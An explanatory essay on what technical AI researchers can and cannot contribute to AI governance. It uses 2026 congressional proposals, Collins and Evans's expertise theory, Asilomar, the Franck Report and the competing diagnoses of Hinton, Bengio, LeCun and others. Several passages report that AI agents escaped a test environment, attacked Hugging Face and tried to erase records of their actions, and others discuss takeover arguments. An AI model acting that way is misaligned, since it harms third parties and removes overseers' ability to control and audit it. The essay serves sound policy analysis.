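# Technical AI researchers as advisers on governing AI risk

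## What AI researchers are asked, and what their training covers

A technical AI researcher is someone whose training and daily work are in building, testing or explaining AI systems, not in law, economics or public administration. Governments increasingly ask these researchers for advice on governance remedies, which are rules, institutions, agreements or public programmes meant to reduce a risk from AI. Most current requests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of what researchers can report about these models comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation can show that a model is able to break into computer systems, but deciding what a legislature should do about it takes knowledge that few researchers gained in their training.

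In the United States the requests multiplied in September 2026. Over the summer hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another frontier developer, and warned publicly that his former employer and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. Within days dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," the policy adviser Sam Silverman told the reporters. He was giving his impression, and a few researchers had testified before committees in earlier years, but other reporting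 fits what he said. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people close to the talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bipartisan safety bill, who said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive.

Senator Bernie Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the planned speakers as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Hinton told lawmakers they had perhaps a year to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the South Korean broadcaster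 SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).

The proposals differed. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with China about guardrails and testing. By early December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some members also wanted a "kill switch", and Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. AP found no clear consensus on which of these could reach final legislation.

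The midterm elections in November gave Democrats both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress convenes in January 2027 and will be able to summon witnesses from the start, but passing laws will be harder. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists three obstacles: the president's veto, the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and Democrats' differences over licensing, federal charters, liability and taxation. Public opinion puts pressure on Congress to act but gives it little help in choosing between, for example, an audit rule and a ban. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.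 That figure combines two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so it is weak evidence of their views on frontier models. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

### The questions inside a remedy

The proposed AI kill switch is a fair test of what legislators are asking, because its supporters consider it an easy case. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in response to the Hugging Face break-in. According to SBS, it would require developers of highly capable models to keep the technical ability to halt or shut down their systems, and would create a procedure for the government to order a shutdown when necessary. Lieu called it very simple and common sense. A member voting on it still needs answers to at least seven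 questions.

| Question | What it means for a kill switch | Does technical training answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How does the harm arise? | By what steps did the agents reach outside systems, and at which step would a shutdown have stopped them? | Mostly |
| How likely is it? | How often will future models act this way in the hands of real users? | In part |
| Which measure would reduce it? | Would the switch work, and would a company use it in time? | In part |
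| Who must act? | The developer, the owner of the data center or a public official? | Barely |
| Can anyone check compliance? | Does the switch exist, does it work, and may an inspector try it? | In part |
| What does it cost? | What do customers lose in a shutdown, and what does the rule do to smaller developers? | Barely |
| Who may decide? | Congress, the states, an agency or a court? | No |

Even the "mostly" in the first row needs qualifying. Researchers are still best placed to find out why models do what they do, but Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that this is getting harder to understand as models become more powerful.

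The rows that read "in part" cause most of the confusion, because a technical answer to half of a question can easily be mistaken for a full answer. On likelihood, for example, a laboratory can run the same evaluation a thousand times and report the share of runs in which a model tried to leave its test environment. But the legislator wants to know the rate outside the laboratory, over several years, for models that nobody has built yet. After hearing Hinton, Senator Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity as a superior, independent species would be reason to take the matter seriously. Nobody has measured that 1%, and his point would hardly change if the figure were half as large. He was saying how much risk he was willing to accept, and an AI researcher has no more standing on that question than he does.

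Engineering also answers only part of the question of whether a shutdown switch would be effective. An engineer can establish whether the switch stops a model on the developer's own servers, and can point out that it does nothing about a copy running on somebody else's. Whether a company would actually press it depends on people and money, since customers rely on the service, a competitor's model is still running, and the first signs of trouble are ambiguous. Checking compliance takes engineering to test the switch, and public administration to give inspectors the right to enter the building, the budget to keep doing so and a penalty to impose.

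Technical training helps little with the remaining questions, beyond supplying some facts about who controls which machines and how many hours a safeguard takes to build. For instance, members of Congress have not agreed on whether federal restrictions should override the growing set of state laws. No evaluation result bears on that question, though a researcher may well have a view on it, as any other citizen may.

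### Contributory and interactional expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, proposed a vocabulary for gaps of this kind. They started from the problem that politicians must often choose whom to believe before scientists have reached agreement. Decades of research in their own discipline had also weakened the old argument that scientists deserve trust because they have special access to the truth. Collins and Evans argued that specialists' advice is valuable because years of experience with an activity have taught them things about it that others do not know. Specialists therefore have a special claim to attention only on matters within their experience.

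They distinguish three levels of expertise. The first is no expertise. The second, interactional expertise, is enough knowledge to hold an interesting conversation with people in a field and to analyse what they do. The third, contributory expertise, is enough to add to the field itself. A review of their later book in American Scientist describes interactional expertise as being able to talk about a field without being able to practise it, and gives Collins as the model case. He spent so long among physicists who search for gravitational waves that his conversation could pass for an expert's, although he could neither run the experiments nor work through the mathematics.

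Collins and Evans argue that scientists have nothing special to offer as scientists outside their own specialism. There, they belong with the rest of the public and have the same right to be heard as any other citizen. Scientists therefore appear twice in the accompanying diagram, once among the experts and once among the public.

A question about the CLAIM Act, a discussion draft circulated by Representative Lori Trahan, illustrates the distinction. According to National Law Review's summary, the act would make developers liable when their AI systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had committed it. Suppose her staff ask a researcher who studies AI agents whether the draft is sound. The researcher has contributory expertise on part of this question, and can work out how a group of agents came to attack an outside server, what warning signs earlier evaluations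 had given, and whether the surviving logs would let a victim prove any of it.

But the draft depends on a comparison with a person, and a person's act is often unlawful only if the person had a certain state of mind. People who litigate or write about liability cases are the ones to work out what a court should consider in place of intent when software performed the act, who should bear the burden of proof, and how the new federal claim should relate to existing state law. A researcher with interactional expertise in law could follow that discussion and usefully object if a lawyer assumed that developers can simply look up a model's reasons for an action, but still could not draft the clause.

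Collins and Evans draw on a study by another sociologist, Brian Wynne, to answer who should combine the two kinds of knowledge. After the Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and scientists from the government and the nuclear industry had to decide how to manage the sheep that grazed there. Local farmers knew a great deal about how the sheep and the rainwater behaved on those hills, but the scientists were reluctant to listen. On Collins and Evans's reading, both groups had contributory expertise, but the scientists lacked the interactional expertise to absorb what the farmers knew. Collins and Evans conclude that two groups' expertise can be combined even if only one group can talk competently with the other, but that only that group can take responsibility for combining it. They also conclude that the other group needs a representative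 who can talk competently with the first, such as a sympathetic scientist who could have put the farmers' case in terms the officials would recognise.

Not every researcher who advises on AI policy has to study law. Congressional staff can learn enough about machine learning to question a researcher well, or a researcher can learn enough about legislation to work with the people drafting it. The exchange fails when neither side has done so, because the senator asks for a rule, the researcher describes a hazard, and each leaves believing that the other will work out a rule to address it.

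Collins and Evans also describe a habit of mind that makes such failures hard to notice. Scientists at the centre of a dispute hear every counter-argument and are slow to become certain, while people further away rely on summaries and become certain sooner. A senator may therefore be more confident in an evaluation result than the people who ran the evaluation. Likewise, a researcher who has read two articles about product liability may find the subject simpler than a liability lawyer would.

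The scheme's inventors admit that its categories don't have sharp boundaries. The categories are ideal types, drawn from case studies and the inventors' own fieldwork. The inventors also allow for what they call referred expertise, meaning that someone who has done serious work in one science understands what it involves and can manage a project in a related science better than a newcomer could. A researcher who has run a company's internal safety tests would bring something similar to a discussion of outside audits, but probably not to one about constitutional law.

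### Asilomar and the Franck Report

Scientists have faced this position before, and two episodes from the twentieth century come out very differently.

The first concerns recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different species. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to work with DNA from a virus that causes tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such material might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the work. In July 1974 he and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until a conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16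 journalists attended the conference in February 1975 at Asilomar in California.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment on the central principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory. Moderate-risk experiments called for gloves, filters on vacuum lines, negative air pressure and microbes with a much reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory. High-risk work required air locks, showers at each exit and treatment of the exhaust air and waste. The participants put off some experiments altogether, including the cloning of toxin genes and work with highly dangerous pathogens. They called the scheme provisional and expected to revise it as knowledge grew. They also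 admitted a gap in their own training. Nobody knew much about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and molecular biologists did not generally do the experiments that would settle it, so they would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology.

The recommendations went to a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of this research. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the second biological level, for example, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed various controls but passed none. The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a statute by withholding money from anyone who ignored them.

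This is one of the clearest cases in history of scientists writing rules that a government then adopted. It is weaker evidence that the rules prevented any harm, because experience within a few years suggested that the dangers had been slight from the beginning, and nobody can tell how the containment levels would have performed against a serious hazard.

In June 1945 seven scientists, chaired by James Franck, wrote to the US government. They worked in wartime secrecy at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised against an unannounced attack on Japan. They proposed that the United States first show the weapon to representatives of the Allied countries in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that if the United States attacked by surprise, it would lose the trust it needed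 for an international agreement on nuclear weapons, and that without an agreement an arms race was certain.

Some of the report is well within its authors' expertise. They explained why secrecy could not last and estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They also suggested that resident inspectors could control the raw material by rationing uranium ore or keeping exact accounts of what happened to every pound. But they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, and they wrote that the problem of control needed study by statesmen and international lawyers.

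The government decided against a demonstration. The Interim Committee, an advisory group of senior officials, had already discussed one on 31 May. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the members feared that the bomb might fail to explode, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its power to shock. On 21 June they confirmed their recommendation to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

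The two sides' technical estimates hardly differed. After talking to the project's industrial contractors, the committee estimated that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production facilities. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, a little over four years later. The two sides disagreed about how Japan's leaders and Moscow would react, and about how to weigh American lives in the present against an arms race in the future.

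The two cases, compared against the seven questions, suggest that a profession can go a long way towards a remedy for its own practice, but much less far when the remedy depends on others. At Asilomar, the people who understood the hazard were also the people who would have to act, and the restrictions applied largely to their own experiments. Their funder could check what they did. The biologists also chose an agenda they could handle themselves. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, acknowledges complaints that the meeting left out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes, and replies that the immediate question was whether the planned experiments were safe. Franck's committee wanted a president, an army and several foreign governments to act differently, and its expertise in physics gave it no power over any of them.

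If that is right, AI researchers should be strongest on matters such as how to isolate a model during testing, and weaker on liability or treaties. Even the first part needs qualifying, because Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work again where economic self-interest or conflicts of values were involved, and frontier AI involves a good deal of both. A biologist in 1975 could postpone an experiment and lose only some time, but a researcher at an AI company works on a commercial product whose schedule someone else sets. The companies also largely pay for their own research, so no public agency can influence it through funding as the NIH could.

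Two cases cannot prove the pattern, though, and these two are especially weak evidence. They differ in nearly everything. One process was public and took months, while the other was secret and had to influence a decision that was weeks away. People also remember them because they are dramatic, and a fair test would need to include the many routine cases in which scientists gave advice and officials only partly listened.

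The second story also contains a counterexample. The Interim Committee had its own panel of four physicists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. Five days after Franck's committee finished, the panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel too disclaimed any special competence in political, social and military problems. Its advice was as far outside physics as that of Franck's group, yet the government followed it. The advice agreed with what the Interim Committee had decided two weeks earlier, which may explain the government's response better than any boundary between professions.

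## Why prominent AI scientists say there is no simple fix

Unlike the physicists of 1945, who disclaimed any special competence in politics but still made a recommendation, Geoffrey Hinton at first declined to make one. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks that underlie today's AI systems. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that requests to talk then reached him every two minutes, and Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, names Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House among those he planned to advise. He had told the Guardian, "I'm not a policy guy." He wished for a fix as simple as "Just stop burning carbon", but could see none.

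### Hinton's position from 2023 to 2026

Hinton made the same point at a technology conference that week. He said he had no "nice simple solution I could push" and was not sure that there was a solution, according to Courthouse News' *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. He did have views on policy, several of which appear in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat than* (Daniel, 2023). He told Reuters that a pause in development was "utterly unrealistic", and CNN that China would not stop if the United States did. He also wrote that development should continue because the possible benefits were so large, but that "comparable resources" should go into making AI safe.

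A government could turn that last suggestion into a research budget or a spending requirement, but it would still have to find out what to spend the money on. Brown reported from the conference, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that Hinton's answer was for people to get together, think hard and see whether there was a solution. Hinton thought that stopping might be rational but that expecting people to stop was naive.

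At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested, as a possible aim for research, that developers should try to build something like maternal instincts into AI systems, so that the systems would still care about people after becoming more intelligent than them. In 2023 he had said that he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. He now offered the example of a baby, whose cries control what its mother does. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem and preferred to talk about AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

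Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build an AI system with the equivalent of maternal attachment. Evolution produced that attachment over a very long time, and nobody can yet write a training procedure that would produce it in a machine, or a test that would confirm its presence. The suggestion is therefore a research aim rather than a policy, since a legislature could fund research on it but could not sensibly require a company to achieve it by a certain date.

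By September 2026 he was asking for more immediate action. At Sanders's closed briefing, he said Congress had about a year to act. Afterward he told reporters that AI had begun to design better AI and that "We need to slow down". He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl", NDTV Profit reported. He also thought there was less time than before. According to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), he had been telling people that AI might overtake them within ten years, but in November he said he was now hearing 18 months from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

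That autumn Hinton also began to call for an independent AI authority modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give the authority "very good statistical evidence" that it does more good than harm. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* he compares the present approach, in which companies release first and face lawsuits later, to what happened with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. The history partly supports him, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up thalidomide's approval in the United States while the drug was injuring thousands of babies elsewhere. The idea of applying drug approval to AI came up at the Senate briefing, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), rather than in research on neural networks, and Hinton endorsed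 it in an interview on 6 October.

Calls to "slow down" leave open who should slow down, by how much and who would enforce it. The approval scheme is more specific, but it is still only an outline. Libnanews' *AI* points out that someone still has to settle who decides, on what evidence, and with what monitoring after release. Even the level of government is unclear, since Tom's Guide describes a federal agency and Libnanews an international authority.

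A check at release would also have come too late for the incident that alarmed Congress, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was still unreleased. Drug law addresses the similar problem in drug trials by requiring a company to file its plans with the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. An AI version would need a similar rule for dangerous tests. An open letter that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed in October comes closer to this by calling for an international body to set standards for containment, the technical barriers that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems.

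Hinton's call for a slowdown is strictly consistent with what he said about a pause. Pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, is a smaller request than stopping, and in the October interview he still said that AI would not stop. But he also told CNN that it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" before people understand how to live with them, which sounds much more like a call for a halt. A legislative aide could not tell from his interviews whether he supports a slowdown or a halt.

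### The carbon comparison

Carbon dioxide emissions are a measurable cause of warming through a mechanism that physicists accept, so climate policy can aim to limit them. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that every further trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. A government can therefore use a temperature limit to calculate how much the world may still emit, regardless of who emits it or where.

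Nobody can do this calculation for AI, because there is no unit for measuring its danger. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton himself has said that experts are guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

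The bus analogy is a fair reply to Huang, because people can reasonably refuse a risk they cannot state precisely, but it is less helpful to a legislator. A bus company would base its 10% estimate on crash records, and a passenger who declines can usually catch the next bus with little inconvenience. Slowing AI might delay medical treatments as well as disasters, and a legislator has to compare the two without a reliable estimate of either.

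Evaluations produce real measurements, but the number of test runs limits what they can show. Suppose a model behaves safely in all of *n* independent test runs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in a thousand. A service that handled a million similar tasks a day could still fail up to a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. Drug regulators have a milder form of this problem with rare side effects, which is one reason they keep monitoring a medicine after approving it. Hinton's "very good statistical evidence" would be hardest to collect for the rare, catastrophic failures that worry him most.

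If researchers had a dependable way of keeping a very capable system to its owner's purposes, a law could simply require it, as building codes require fire exits. Hinton thinks they have no such method, and his reasons have changed little since 2023. Being intelligent is separate from wanting what people want, he says, so making a system more capable does not improve its aims. A system that can set its own intermediate goals is likely to find that more control helps with almost any of them. He thinks keeping it off the internet would not be enough, because a system that can talk to people can persuade them to act for it.

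The evidence for this argument about what capable systems would tend to do is still mixed. The Hugging Face attack fits the argument, since the agents attacked an outside company for information that might help them with a test. But the attack doesn't establish that a more capable system would seek control over people, and it might equally have been the work of badly supervised software with a narrow aim.

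Benefits and harms are also harder to separate with AI than with energy. A wind farm can supply electricity without the carbon dioxide that comes from burning fuel, but the useful and dangerous abilities of an AI model are often the same. A model that can find a security flaw for a company to fix can also find it for a thief. Hinton gave AI's benefits as a reason its development would be hard to stop. In 2023 he kept his own investment in the AI company Cohere because he thought language models had many helpful uses in medicine and elsewhere.

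A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so each country has a reason to let others go first, even if it accepts the science. Losing control of AI would be different if Hinton is right. In 2023 he argued that a takeover would be bad for everyone, so countries ought to be able to cooperate against it. A government convinced of this would gain nothing by winning the AI race. Most governments are not convinced, and they can see military and commercial advantages in being ahead. Whether rivals would cooperate therefore depends partly on whether they accept the hazard, which the scientists are still arguing about.

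The European Union's summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026 gives a fair idea of where governments stand. The two outside guests in the discussion were Hinton and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Mensch spoke about European competitiveness, and Freedom Bunker reports that the leaders came mostly to talk about catching up with the United States and China.

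Even willing governments would need verification, a way for outsiders to check compliance with a rule or agreement. Inspectors can estimate much of a country's carbon emissions from records of the fuel it produces, imports and burns. Large data centers are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But a data center looks the same from the outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a finished model is a set of files that somebody can copy.

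However, the comparison makes climate policy look simpler than it is. Governments signed their first climate treaty in 1992, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024, by the Global Carbon Project's count. Climate scientists have known for decades that the world needs to "just stop burning carbon," but that leaves other people to argue over who stops first, how fast, what replaces the fuel and who compensates coal towns.

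Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace its development, some lawmakers replied that this was too little and demanded a ban on superintelligence. A ban is easy to state, but it would need a definition of superintelligence, and companies have no accepted test for whether a model they are about to train will meet it. Carbon is simpler in this respect, because a chemist can tell whether a fuel contains it.

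Hinton had considered this answer in 2023, when he called stopping perhaps rational but naive. He knew of a simple measure, then, but set it aside because he expected companies and countries to keep competing. That was a forecast about politics, which is outside his specialism.

The treaty that best matches Hinton's wish is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists had identified the mechanism, and the small number of companies that made the chemicals could develop substitutes. The substitutes probably mattered as much as the science, since they let people keep their refrigerators. AI policy has no such substitute yet, though one of Hinton's fellow prizewinners is trying to develop one.

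### Four diagnoses and their remedies

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, said in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but more optimistic by temperament. He worried that announcing doom would not help anybody. But a few weeks later he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, according to the New Statesman. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI designs meant to be safe from the start.

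Bengio traces the danger to agency, meaning a system's capacity to pursue its own goals by acting in the world. His proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals. It would explain what it observed and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Developers could use it to check other systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The design might reduce the danger from any company that used it, but customers want agents that do things, and one company's safe design doesn't stop a competitor from choosing an unsafe one, so Bengio also wants regulation. Late in 2026 he asked workers at frontier companies to consider leaving, and Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks before*, connects the appeal with an effort to gain time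 both for safer designs and for the law.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the same award, regards the recent incidents as engineering failures. He has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that regulating AI research for fear of superhuman machines is like regulating jet airliners in 1925. He wants better design, with legal rules for products but not for research. He proposes systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. When Hinton brought up maternal instincts in 2025, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. Both men think safety has to come from how the system works, but they disagree about how close the danger is, and therefore about whether governments need to slow developers down while engineers work on it.

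The Hugging Face attack partly supports both readings. The test environment failed to contain the agents, and security engineers know a good deal about how to build stronger ones. But the agents also tried to erase records of their actions, and a stronger barrier would not have changed whatever led them to try. Calling something an engineering failure also doesn't show that it needs no law. Most air crashes are engineering or human failures, and aviation is one of the most closely regulated industries.

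Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the view that AI is a separate and possibly superintelligent species. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They argue that inventing new methods, building products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limits, so people and organisations have time to adapt and can stay in control. They mean "normal technology" as a description of AI now, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

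Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm from any source, together with policies that reduce uncertainty about the risks. They argue that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, with inequality among the likely results. This is a serious argument, but someone who puts more weight on superintelligence could reply that light rules designed for a normal technology would be disastrous if AI turned out not to be one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and say that they have not tried to estimate probabilities. A legislator who worries about the worst tenth of outcomes could agree with them about the median and still want stricter rules.

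The Hugging Face attack, which happened more than a year after the essay appeared, poses a problem for one part of its argument. Slow adoption gives society time to prepare for harm from products that hospitals and banks choose to use, but Hugging Face had not chosen to use the agents that attacked it, which came out of another company's test. The attack also supports the case for resilience, since strong defences make a target safer from both human hackers and AI agents, and its owners can improve them without first settling the argument about superintelligence.

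Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot choose what aims an AI system ends up with. Developers do not write a modern system line by line, but train it by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system far more capable than people, with aims even slightly different from theirs, would have reason to take resources that people need and would be able to do so, leaving no chance for a second attempt. They propose an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence, with enforcement against countries that try.

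If the premises are nearly certain, the remedy follows, because almost no economic cost would be a good reason to reject it. The weakest step is probably from "developers cannot choose a system's aims precisely" to "its aims will be fatal". Present systems often, though not reliably, behave as their developers intend, and nobody can safely test whether a much more capable system would do the same. Hinton agrees that a takeover would allow no second chance, but his estimate of 10% to 20% leaves far more room for doubt. He told Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people could still do many things to prevent extinction but were not putting nearly enough effort into them.

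### Five answers to one proposal

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. These researchers all responded to the same proposal at about the same time, so their answers help separate disagreement about the hazard from disagreement about politics.

| Researcher | Response in spring 2023 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Signed | Governments needed time to catch up |
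| Hinton | Called a pause unrealistic | Rival companies and China would carry on |
| Yudkowsky | Did not sign | Six months was far too little |
| LeCun | Did not sign | He rejected the letter's premise |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Called the letter misleading | It neglected harms that were already happening |

Bengio and Hinton shared a prize for related work and described the danger in similar terms in the same week, but Bengio supported the pause and Hinton dismissed it. Their technical views hardly explain the difference. They disagreed about whether asking for a pause would achieve anything, and their temperaments may also have played a part, as Bengio thought.

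LeCun refused because he saw no danger that called for a pause, so persuading him that China would honour one would not have changed his mind. The same goes for Narayanan and Kapoor, and for two critics who answered Hinton in 2023. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something farther off. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, thought that talk of extinction harmed "real pragmatic policy efforts". Lawmakers already have tools for the harms on Mitchell's list, such as discrimination law, so Hinton's remark that there is no simple solution applies much better to loss of control than to AI in general.

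People can also agree on the hazard while disagreeing about the science behind it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through one of Hinton's television interviews line by line in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* and concluded that Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake. Huang rejects Hinton's predictions altogether, but he told the same interviewer that AI laboratories that lack control of their systems should not ship them. Hinton's approval scheme rests on much the same condition, except that an independent authority would decide whether a company has met it.

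Hinton's own change of mind is harder to interpret because several things changed between 2023 and 2026. He came to expect dangerous systems sooner, a serious incident occurred, and the head of a leading AI company asked for a slower pace. His forecast about rivalry seems to have changed less. In 2023 he predicted that companies and China would keep developing AI, and in October 2026 he still held that AI would not stop. He did tell Kennedy that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument for pressing ahead in case China gets there first, but he could doubt that argument and still expect China to continue.

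## Separating findings, forecasts and value judgements

Hinton's doubts about Anthropic's argument combine a forecast of what China will do with a value judgement about which risks are worth taking. Neither is a result from computer science, which listeners can easily miss when the speaker is a famous computer scientist. An adviser's first step is therefore to say whether each statement is a finding, a forecast or a value judgement.

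Bengio drew part of this distinction in September 2026, at an event in New York during the United Nations General Assembly. He co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members had been answering questions about Coxon's warnings. According to the news agency AFP, he wanted people to separate what scientists know about AI's risks from what they have only "plausibly extrapolated" from that evidence, where experts still disagree. Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, another panel member, said that investing in fear was "not that helpful". Her remark fits neither of Bengio's categories because it is mostly a view about how scientists ought to behave, so an adviser needs a third category for value judgements.

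A finding is something that someone has observed or measured by a method others can check. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, similarly requires the methods behind what he calls rigorous evidence to be transparent, replicable and sound. An extrapolation applies a finding beyond the conditions in which it was observed, for instance to a later model or to users outside the laboratory, and this requires an assumption. A value judgement is about what is good, fair or worth risking. Repeating a measurement can show that a finding was wrong, and most extrapolations are eventually tested, but two people who accept every measurement can still disagree about a value judgement.

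Many statements in the public debate mix findings, forecasts and value judgements. "This model is too dangerous to release" combines a test result, a forecast of what users would do with the model, and a value judgement about how much danger is too much. Separating these parts takes away some of the statement's force, but it lets a senator accept the test result, question the forecast and reject the value judgement.

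People can also draw opposite forecasts from the same finding. Nobody seriously disputes that AI companies use AI systems in their own research. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, reports that some observers see this as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

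### One model, three time horizons

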